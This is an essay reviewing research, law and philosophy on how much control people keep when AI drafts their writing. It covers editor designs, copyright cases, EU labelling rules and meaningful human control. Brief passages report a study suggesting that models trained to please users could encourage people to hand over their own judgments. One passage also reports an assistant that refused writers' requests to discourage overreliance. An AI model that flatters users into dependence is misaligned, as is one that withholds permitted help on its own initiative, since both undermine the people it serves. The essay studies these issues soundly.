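Paying people for originality changed what they did with a chatbot's drafts, but tenants writing letters don't get paid for originality. Researchers have therefore tried changing the tool. If users gain control when one feature changes and the model stays the same, that feature was probably part of what limited their control. Most of these experiments measure how much people feel a text is their own. Fewer measure what ended up in it, so we may not know whether a design that increased people's sense of ownership also gave them more influence over the text.

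### Keeping changes small

A tenant who asks a chatbot to fix a letter's grammar usually gets the whole letter back, and pasting it in is easier than picking out the corrections. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat window with a GPT-4o tool that attached comments to particular passages, as in Microsoft Word. Twenty-two students each revised four essays by other people, two with each interface, and had eight minutes per essay.

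When asked to improve grammar, word choice and style, students changed 22.5% of the document with the chat window and 6.8% with the comments. They also pasted less text at a time with the comments (35 words on average, compared with 199 with the chat window). When asked to improve the argument and organization, they still pasted less at a time with the comments, but the share of the document they changed did not differ significantly between the two.

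Students also rated their control higher with the comments, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.5. The work took about as long but was more mentally demanding, at 80.7 out of 100 compared with 51.8. One student said of the chat window, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

A smaller edit is an improvement only if the rest of the text didn't need changing. These essays had noticeable errors, so some of the extra changes in the chat condition may have been useful corrections. Lou and colleagues conclude that quality was comparable, but they report no ratings of the revised essays. The students also hadn't written the essays, so they had no intentions of their own to protect.

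*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) tested an editor that suggested one sentence at a time, only when the writer asked. GPT-4o wrote the suggestions, which stayed grey until the writer accepted them. In late 2025, 176 people used the editor to write a business proposal and a cover letter, and wrote an email without AI for comparison.

The model wrote about 30% of the final text in both AI tasks. On a seven-point scale, writers' sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter, though this may be partly because the documents were of different kinds. The model's share was about the same in the experiment with biased assistants, whose suggestions appeared without a request. One writer whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed described those suggestions as "more like a default". Showing short suggestions only on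 request evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use few of them. People might have adopted even more if the suggestions had been longer, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, supplied a sample of their earlier writing, which allows a cleaner comparison. GPT-4o summarized the style of each sample in five traits, such as tone and formality, and matched its suggestions to them. This raised participants' sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the model's share of the text by five percentage points.

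This could still have given writers more control. If the suggestions were closer to what each writer would have written, the writer's own style had more effect on the result. But the matching may also have made the model's contribution harder to notice, and it did not ensure that the content was what the writer wanted to say.

### Making the user commit first

Another approach is to have users do some of the thinking before they see the model's text. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six ways of slowing down a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Twenty-four people each wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. With the ordinary chatbot, they rated their ownership of the text 2 out of 5 on average, and the table shows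 how much higher their other ratings were.

| How the person wrote | Gain in felt ownership |
|---|---|
| Alone | 2.71 |
| With a chatbot that only asked questions | 2.25 |
| With prompts of at least 20 words and replies about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| With replies of one sentence | 1.38 |
| With replies visible for 15 seconds at a time | 1.21 |
| Drafting an answer before the chatbot replied | 1.04 |
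| Holding down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

Drafting an answer before the model wrote anything raised ownership about as much as holding down four keys, which required no ideas. Drafting was also the only design that did not significantly improve people's recall of what they had written. Chen and Gero suggest this was because the model still wrote fairly complete prose afterwards, which people could adopt without much thought.

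People remembered their writing better when the chatbot withheld finished paragraphs. Recall rose from 0.38 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the chatbot only asked questions, not far below the 0.88 for people who wrote alone. When the chatbot gave one-sentence replies, nearly everyone could later pick out a sentence they had written from four options, compared with 63% of those who had used the ordinary chatbot.

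Memory is only indirect evidence of control, and the study did not measure how much of each paragraph came from the model. The drawbacks are clearer. All six designs took longer on average than writing alone, so someone who mainly wanted a paragraph of their own would have done better without a chatbot. Some people also avoided the rules. One met the 20-word minimum by adding strings of single letters, and another by pasting in the model's earlier answers.

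The evidence is better for making people give a reason when they accept a suggestion. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran a trial with students on a data science course. The students wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion, for example, recommended an invented or misapplied theory and cited fictitious references. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and 64 also had to write a brief reason.

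| | Click only | Click and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The gap between the acceptance rates for sound and flawed suggestions grew from 16 to 45 percentage points. Having to give reasons therefore made students more discerning, not just more suspicious. This is a measured effect on what users let into a text, whatever they felt about owning it. (The fall in the share who accepted everything was not quite significant.)

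Another 62 students could accept all the suggestions at once, and 32% did, almost the same share as when students had to decide on each one separately. This is surprising because students in the AnchoredAI study said that separate comments made them think about each change. The difference may be that those students had to make each change themselves, whereas students in the trial could accept one with a click.

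Writing reasons also raised the median time spent on the decisions from about two minutes to five among students who didn't accept everything. The extra time may explain part of the effect, and being asked for a reason may have hinted that something was wrong. Many reasons were thin, such as "it's reasonable", and only 14 of the students who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory mentioned a factual problem.

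The benefit would be smaller in ordinary use, because half of the suggestions in the trial were flawed. Suppose that only 5 in 100 are flawed and the acceptance rates stay the same. For every 100 suggestions, users would accept about 3.3 flawed ones if they gave no reasons and 2.1 if they did. Writing 100 reasons to keep out roughly one flawed suggestion might be worthwhile for a contract but hardly for most letters.

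### Recording who asked for each change

After six revisions, a tenant may find that the deadline has disappeared and not know which request removed it. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) describes Reactant, a system that keeps track of which request led to each edit. The writer types each request into the document, next to the passage it concerns. An AI agent carries out the request and lists the words it added, deleted or transformed. The software checks that these edits turn the old text into the new one, then stores the request with both versions. The writer can later click on a word to see the request that introduced it. The writer can also mark words that the agent must not change, so the tenant could protect the deadline in advance.

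The check shows that the record matches what happened to the text, but not that the agent understood the request or that the change was correct.

The evidence that Reactant helps comes from three of Xiao's colleagues, who each used it for at least 100 requests over more than four months. There was no comparison group. One colleague, puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, used the tool's records to trace it to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. Such records can make up for users' poor memory of what the AI contributed, a problem Zindulka and colleagues found. But they give users more control only if somebody notices a problem and looks it up. In this case the colleague noticed, not the student who had worked on the passage.

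### Learning what a user keeps asking for

If the tenant asks for a blunter letter every time, a tool could learn to start with a blunt one. Two earlier methods, PRELUDE and CIPHER, infer a written description of a user's preferences from their hand edits and add it to later prompts. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) instead learns from the changes people request in a chat, without putting the preferences into words.

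As a model writes a reply, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. For each past conversation s, the most successful version of UPSHIFT averages these numbers over the first reply and over the last one, then takes the difference:

dₛ = hₛ(last) − hₛ(first).

The average of dₛ over all the user's conversations is their preference direction, v. When the user makes a new request, the method adds this direction to the model's internal state z:

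z′ = z + αv,

where α sets the strength. Suppose the lists had only two numbers and three conversations gave differences of (2, 3), (2, −4) and (2, 1). The average is (2, 0). The change that the user wanted every time survives, while the changes that depended on the topic cancel out.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, each played by a language model that had facts from a real person's LinkedIn profile. Another model with the same profile then compared replies on new topics. Using each user's own direction raised the Elo rating of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, from 1364 to 1605. (Elo is the system that ranks chess players, and a gap of this size corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.)

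Replacing a user's direction with someone else's lowered the rating by only 32 to 72 points. That comparison covered five users and was separate from the main test, but it suggests that much of the improvement would have pleased almost anyone. Only the part of the improvement specific to a user gives that user more control in the counterfactual sense.

With real users, the tool could also learn the wrong thing. If earlier drafts have already changed what the tenant asks for, the tool will build that drift into the next first draft. The tool learns nothing from a tenant who puts up with a diplomatic letter without complaining. Users could read and correct a written description of their preferences, but they can't do that with a list of numbers.

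### When the system leads the writing

Most of these designs restrict the model, but *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) gives it a larger role. The system leads the user through setting a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting and revising. At each stage it asks questions, offers choices or invites comments. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, one with CoWriter and one with an ordinary chat window and shared document. They worked from ten research papers per topic, and both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

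Eleven students said they would be more willing to put their name to the post written with CoWriter, and one chose the other post. Nine found CoWriter less demanding and three found it more demanding. CoWriter sessions were also slightly shorter, averaging 62 minutes compared with 68. Independent readers tended to prefer the CoWriter posts for their fluency and interest, and rated them higher for qualities such as personal experience and storytelling.

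The students clearly had a better experience with CoWriter than with the ordinary tool, but whether they had more control is less clear. The main measure of participation counts their direct responses to the system's questions, options and proposals. Students gave 235 of these responses with CoWriter and 109 with the ordinary tool. A student who answered "yes" to ten proposals would count as engaged ten times, even if the system had thought of everything in the text. Students took the initiative themselves at about the same rate with both tools.

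Still, a tool can lead the conversation with its questions while the user's answers determine what the text says. Conversations with CoWriter covered goals and outlines much more often than those with the ordinary tool, so students could say what they wanted before they had a draft to react to. The readers' ratings also suggest that the students' writing included more of their own experience.

The choices that a system offers can also steer people. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) tested a Google DeepMind tool that shows its assumptions and asks multiple-choice questions before it makes an image, story or video. The study had only eight participants and no control group. On a scale where 3 means no change, participants rated the tool's effect on their sense of agency at 4.09 and on their sense of ownership at 3.22. After choosing among options at every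 step, one participant didn't know whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Choosing among suggested images helped people who had a target in front of them, but someone without a clear goal may form one from the options.

Researchers could test whether CoWriter gives users more control by recruiting authors with opposing views on a topic, recording those views in advance and having the authors write with both tools. If the posts written with CoWriter differed more from one another, and in ways that matched the authors' views, CoWriter would have given them more control. The present results are good evidence that users felt more ownership but only suggestive evidence that they had more influence on the text.

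### Why people turn down tools that serve their aims

People don't always prefer a tool that gives them what they say they want. When Röttger and colleagues offered writers drafts that distorted their views less, fewer writers preferred the AI version to their own. One reason may be that the drawbacks of such tools are easier to see than the benefits. A tenant notices the extra time spent giving reasons but may never learn which mistake those reasons prevented. One of Chen and Gero's participants complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

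A tool can also intervene at the wrong time. Another participant already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information, so the chatbot that only asked questions got in the way. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) studied 22 creative writers using an assistant that tried to discourage overreliance by refusing requests. It similarly found that writers accepted refusals more readily when these suited their situation and preferences.

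People may also be wrong about what they want from a tool. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices between hypothetical situations in which they might want help with a draft. They ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had almost no effect on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions based on their stated priorities were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for those based on their behaviour.

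Users' behaviour alone may be a poor guide for designers. If people mostly choose whatever saves effort, a tool built around their choices would drop every check that takes time, including those they would be glad to have after a serious mistake. But turning down a check can also be sensible. A tenant in a freezing flat may care much more about sending the letter today than about its tone.

Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch the checks on and off, and letting users do so would respect such differences. But the people who switched them on might be the ones who already read their drafts carefully. Tao and colleagues raise a related concern that written reasons may be most helpful to students who already know enough to spot a bad suggestion.

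## What counts as human oversight in law and philosophy

A tool can prompt people to check a draft, but it can't settle how much checking is enough. A tenant might glance at the heating letter, compare it with their notes, or ask for six revisions and reread only the last one, and could describe any of these as overseeing the model. Courts, regulators and philosophers have set relevant standards, but for different purposes, so someone can meet one and fail another. Copyright law determines who made a work, while the EU's labelling rules set out when readers need to know that AI produced a text. Philosophers use the idea of meaningful human control to work out when a person can fairly answer for what a machine does.

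### An image made with 624 prompts

In 2022 Jason Allen won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made with the image generator Midjourney. He said he wrote and revised prompts at least 624 times before he got an image he wanted to keep. He then enlarged it and corrected flaws in Photoshop. The US Copyright Office refused to register the whole picture because, in its view, Midjourney had produced most of it. The Office was willing to consider Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the rest, but he declined and sued.

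The Office defends the refusal in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). US copyright protects the way a work expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. Allen said his prompts covered things such as subject, tone, style, colour and composition. The Office regards these as ideas, which Midjourney turned into a particular picture. It compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one.

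On this view, Allen's 624 prompts count against him, since someone who could determine the result wouldn't have needed so many. The Office also points to a single Midjourney prompt, "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers. They differed in shape, shade and eye colour, so the prompt can't have determined those details.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. A photographer doesn't make the light or the landscape, yet the US Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photograph can have an author. Allen adds that the law has long protected lucky accidents, which an artist may adopt as their own. He relies on a 1951 appeals court opinion, which suggested that a copyist startled by a clap of thunder could claim the resulting variation.

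The Office replies that copyright in a photograph covers only contributions like those of the photographer in the 1884 case, who posed the sitter, chose the costume and arranged the light. It reads the remark about thunder as applying to a copyist's own slip, not to something that another person or a machine made.

Allen's comparison to photography is harder to dismiss if the photographer works on the street, takes 600 pictures without arranging any of them, and keeps one. But that photographer still determines nearly everything in the frame by choosing where to stand and when to press the shutter, while a short prompt determines much less. The important difference is how much the prompt leaves open, not whether the output is random. Even if a generator always returned the same owl for the same prompt, the prompt would still leave the owl's eyes unspecified. The Office couldn't check how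 much Allen's prompts left open because he refused to disclose them, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick.

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, goes further than the Office and argues that generating an image by probabilities breaks the causal link between a person's intent and the finished expression. This is too strong as a claim about control, because people who tried to copy target images got somewhat closer by rewriting their requests, which could not have happened if the link were broken. People can also steer the result by choosing among images, but copyright law gives that choice little weight. Allen himself concedes that picking one shell on a beach may not make someone its owner.

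The Office's argument also depends on how Allen used Midjourney. He could only accept or reject each image as a whole, and nothing in the record shows that his first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney handled the 624th. The Office says the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that can edit an image step by step. The argument is therefore weaker for a letter revised in a chat, where earlier requests affect later drafts, although the model still chooses most of the words.

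The court does not seem to have ruled yet on Allen's motion, which Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described as pending in July. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) notes that it appears settled that AI cannot itself be the author, after the Supreme Court declined to hear an earlier case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. How much a person must contribute remains open. Even a win for the Copyright Office might not answer this, because the court could find only that the Office's refusal was reasonable on the evidence it had.

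Chinese courts have given repeated prompting more weight. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court protected an image of a young woman that the claimant had made with Stable Diffusion. The court found original intellectual work in his choice of prompts and settings and in the adjustments he made after seeing earlier versions. The Zhangjiagang People's Court later refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs made with Midjourney, because the claimant could not document how their own choices had shaped the images. The two decisions are compatible if repeated prompting can count as authorship but claimants must prove what they contributed.

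Authorship is a poor test of control. An executive who dictates the substance of a letter may determine everything that matters in it without being its author. Someone who types every word of an essay is its author, even if an assistant's suggestions determined which topics it covers.

### Review before publication in the EU

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act deals with disclosure to readers rather than authorship. Since 2 August 2026, it has required organizations and professionals to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule doesn't cover the tenant's letter because it is private correspondence, but it would probably cover a housing charity that posts AI-drafted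 advice on tenants' rights.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain that the review requires one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that someone with the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance uses that authority in practice. Spell-checking doesn't qualify, and neither does an automated review, a written editorial policy or a quick approval. In one of the Commission's examples of failure, a second AI system reviews and edits an article before a human editor checks only the grammar.

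Whoever holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and the Commission says the public should be able to find their identity and contact details easily. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the maximum fine for breaking the Act's transparency rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

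Suppose an adviser at the charity asks a chatbot to revise a page about heating repairs five times. To review the page in the Commission's sense, the adviser has to read the finished version and check what it says about the law. Asking for a simpler or friendlier version does not count as a review, however often the adviser does it.

If the adviser approves the page and then has the chatbot shorten it, the charity may lose the exemption, because any substantive AI change after sign-off cancels it. The rule is sensible, since a model can preserve a document through many edits and then damage it badly in one. But the adviser can't tell whether a change was substantive without rereading the page, since even a grammar edit can reverse an argument. Making the last corrections by hand would avoid the problem.

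The guidelines call for accuracy but don't require the text to represent the reviewer's own views. A fact-checker might find no error in a paragraph that makes its writer seem more extreme than they are. This limit is reasonable for a rule meant to protect readers from deception and misinformation, but it means a person can pass the Commission's test while the model's wording determines how they come across.

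Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines policies that let governments use algorithms as long as a person has some oversight of the final decision. Green argues that if people can't oversee the algorithms as intended, these policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their flaws.

Article 50(4) covers publications rather than government decisions, but the same objection applies to its exemption. Suppose a public agency publishes 1,000 AI-drafted notices a year, 50 of the drafts contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 30. The other 20 are published with the error and without a label that might have made readers more careful. The Commission partly answers the objection by insisting on knowledge and fact-checking, which excludes reviewers who only sign their names. But it sets no standard for how many errors reviewers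 must catch, and even experts can miss many, as the physicians who edited AI-drafted replies did.

### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Philosophers developed the idea of meaningful human control in debates about autonomous weapons. Many people wanted a human to stay involved, but *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that involving someone doesn't guarantee that they are effective. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

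A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. According to Nozick, a person who knows that something is true would not have believed it if it had been false. In the same way, a system that tracks someone's reasons would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.

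They illustrate tracking with software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

A letter can suit the tenant through the same kind of luck. If the tenant wants a polite letter and the model writes politely for everyone, the result is right but doesn't track the tenant's reasons. Testing whether the model tracks them would require seeing what it writes for a tenant who wants to be blunt. This test is almost the same as the one in the counterfactual definition of control, with reasons in place of aims.

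The difference between reasons and aims matters when a request expresses only part of what someone wants. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track a person's immediate (proximal) reasons perfectly and still fail to track their deeper (distal) ones. The tenant may ask for a warmer letter because they think a friendly landlord will repair the heating sooner. If the model adds a friendly opening and removes the deadline, it makes the letter warmer as requested but undermines the tenant's aim of getting the heating repaired sooner.

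The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how nobody might meet both requirements. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

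Something similar could happen with a chatbot. Its developers may know that revisions sometimes change passages the user didn't mention, but regard each finished text as the user's responsibility. The user accepts that responsibility but assumes that the model changed only what they asked it to.

The conditions do not fully test whether the user is in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to belong to a designer or legislator instead of the person operating the system. A chatbot that refuses to write a threatening letter may be tracking its developer's reasons, and so could be under meaningful human control even though it isn't doing what the tenant wants. The conditions also concern moral reasons, so they barely apply to paragraph length and matter more for a legal threat or medical advice.

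*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies the tracing condition to AI-assisted academic writing. Its test is whether the person directing the AI understood the text and endorses it as their own intellectual contribution, and it proposes a log that records the reasoning behind individual decisions. The log would let others see whether the writer had thought about a change, but the reasons could still be poor, like those of the students who justified accepting a suggestion with "it's reasonable."

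### Reasons that change during the work

The tracking condition is easiest to apply when a person has their reasons before the system acts, but writers often discover their reasons by reading a draft. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) therefore proposes *dynamic-reflexive tracking*, a version for creative work in which reasons may change during the process. It has four conditions, and the table applies them to the heating letter.

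| Condition | What it requires | How a drafting loop could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Diachronic reason formation | Reasons can form and change during the work | A personalized tool keeps writing the kind of letter the tenant used to like |
| Reflective uptake | The person considers new reasons and accepts or rejects them | The tenant comes to prefer a diplomatic tone only because every draft has it |
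| Trajectory efficacy | New reasons change how the work develops | The tenant decides to ask for a rent reduction, but later drafts still request only a repair |
| Contestability and redirection | The person can reject the default direction and start a new one | Each version becomes polite again after the tenant objects |

Cao also keeps a minimal version of the tracing condition, which requires an identifiable person who understands the AI's role well enough to answer for the main choices. Cao thinks that even together, these requirements are not sufficient for authorship.

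They are meant to exclude cases like this one. Someone asks for "a cat in boots" and gets a picture of a cat in boots. The request specified so little that nearly everything else in the picture came from the model's defaults, even though the system seems to have followed the request perfectly. The person can regenerate the picture, reject versions and pick a favourite. But Cao argues that if all the versions come from the same narrow range, the person's own reasons may still have had very little effect on the work.

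Cao thinks delegation becomes worrying when a person hands over the judgment as well as the work. Someone who can't paint may know exactly what they want to express about their family, and a model can give them a way to express it. By this standard, a tenant who writes poorly but knows what to demand and why could have a model write the whole letter and still control it.

The condition of reflective uptake distinguishes between learning from a draft and merely getting used to it, and it is the hardest condition to verify. Cao suggests that creators ask themselves questions modelled on those that investors ask company founders, such as whether they would still want to express the same thing if they weren't using AI. Since people often remember a chatbot's idea as their own, creators would do better to write down their answers before the first draft.

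### When people hand over what they want to say

AI companies don't seem to have claimed outright that iterating keeps people in charge. Anthropic comes closest when it counts iteration as augmentation, but that label classifies how people use AI and doesn't establish who decided what. A study led by Anthropic researchers gives reason to distinguish between the type of use and who made the decisions.

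In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest.

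The potential for actions that don't fit a person's values is the most relevant to drafting. It arose most often through what Sharma and colleagues call *complete scripting*, in which Claude wrote ready-to-use text for matters such as relationships and careers. In one group of conversations, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges. They appeared to accept Claude's wording with little or no change, and they immediately asked for the next message.

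These people had long exchanges with the model, mostly asking for one new message after another. The finding shows that a person can go back and forth with a chatbot a hundred times and leave nearly all the wording to it, but it doesn't show what happens when someone revises a single text.

Each of the three kinds of severe potential appeared in fewer than 0.1% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Signs that someone had actually acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations. Some of these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

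The last figure is probably too low, since most people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot. The figures for potential are probably too high, because a person who asks for the exact words of a breakup message may be glad to have them. The ratings are also approximate. They fell within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The difference between personal and technical conversations is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact rates are less certain.

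In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of handover received a higher than average share of thumbs-up. People who give ratings aren't a random sample, and they rate an answer before they have seen its consequences. Still, the result suggests that a developer who trained a model only to please its users could make such handovers more common.

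### A speechwriter, an architect and a lawyer

People were putting their names to words drafted by others long before chatbots existed, so a sensible standard can't rule out all delegation. A politician might explain a position to a speechwriter, object to parts of the draft, deliver the speech and defend it afterwards. Even if the politician wrote none of it, this meets the tracking condition, because the speechwriter would have produced a different speech for someone with other convictions. It also meets the tracing condition, because the politician understands the text and answers for it.

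A politician who delivers a speech without reading it beforehand has as much power to change it as one who reviews it first. Trusting the speechwriter may be reasonable, but the politician can't explain or defend the speech until they have read it.

Sharma and colleagues note that some members of the British House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. A politician who does this can meet the same conditions by giving the model their position and reasons and checking the result. This takes more work than using a good speechwriter, who learns over the years what the politician would never say and asks when something is unclear. One model's defaults can also shape the speeches of politicians in every party, while a speechwriter's habits affect only a few clients.

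An architect's client has less understanding of what they approve. The client describes the house they want and sends back plans that don't suit them. US law doesn't make the client an author, and the Copyright Office cites *M.G.B. Homes*, in which even a thumbnail sketch did not support a claim of joint authorship. The client can control the number of bedrooms but probably can't tell whether a beam will hold the roof. This is acceptable because the architect can tell and is responsible for the design's safety.

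A tenant who writes a letter with a chatbot has no expert to rely on in the way a client relies on an architect. The developer's staff understand the model in general, but they never see the letter. Only the tenant can answer for what it says about housing law, so the tenant needs to understand the draft better than a client needs to understand a building plan, or to find someone who understands it.

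A lawyer who signs an AI-drafted brief in US federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the legal arguments have a basis and the factual claims have support. The rule applies no matter who wrote the brief, so a lawyer who has checked every argument and citation has met it even if a model produced the entire text.

Checking the text of a brief may not be enough to serve the client. A brief can cite real cases accurately but leave out the client's best defence, and the lawyer will notice only if they already know what the brief should contain. It can also be accurate but hostile when the client wants a quick settlement. The lawyer would then have verified the text without making sure that it tracked the client's reasons.

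### Whether a veto is enough

These standards may seem too demanding, since the tenant could have changed any word of the letter and chose to send it. That is often enough to make the tenant responsible for the letter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome. Likewise, a tenant who knowingly sends an unread letter can't put all the blame on the model.

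The coin toss also shows why responsibility is different from control, since the person answers for the outcome without having determined which way the coin fell. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes that people can lose the ability to steer a system while remaining technically "in-the-loop" or legally liable for it. Similarly, an employer who gives someone a veto over hundreds of AI drafts a day can blame that person for mistakes but may not have gained any oversight.

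None of the standards treats a veto alone as sufficient for its purpose. Allen could reject any image and rejected hundreds, yet the Copyright Office denies that he controlled the expression in the one he kept. The Commission requires editors to use their authority in practice. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens, not by what the person could have done. In one of their examples, someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't reflect their position, they have been disempowered, even though they could have submitted a different one.

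A better version of the objection is that a veto can be effective without being used. A minister might approve a trusted speechwriter's drafts unchanged for a year and still be in full control, because the minister would have stopped a bad one. The tracking condition supports this, since it depends on what would have happened if the minister's reasons had been different, not on how often the minister intervened.

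But an unused veto works only if the person would notice a bad draft and act on it, and people often miss false statements and small shifts in tone. Even if they notice the problem, rejecting a draft doesn't produce a better one. A tenant who wants an informal letter and has turned down ten formal ones must still find a request that works or write the letter themselves, and people turn to a model partly because they lack the time or skill to write on their own.

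An organization that relies on a reviewer's veto can test it by putting known errors into some drafts, along with changes of emphasis that the reviewer has said they would reject. Before publication, it would withdraw any of these drafts that the reviewer approved. A hundred approvals in a row show very little about whether the reviewer would reject a bad draft, but catching 18 of 20 planted faults is good evidence that they would.
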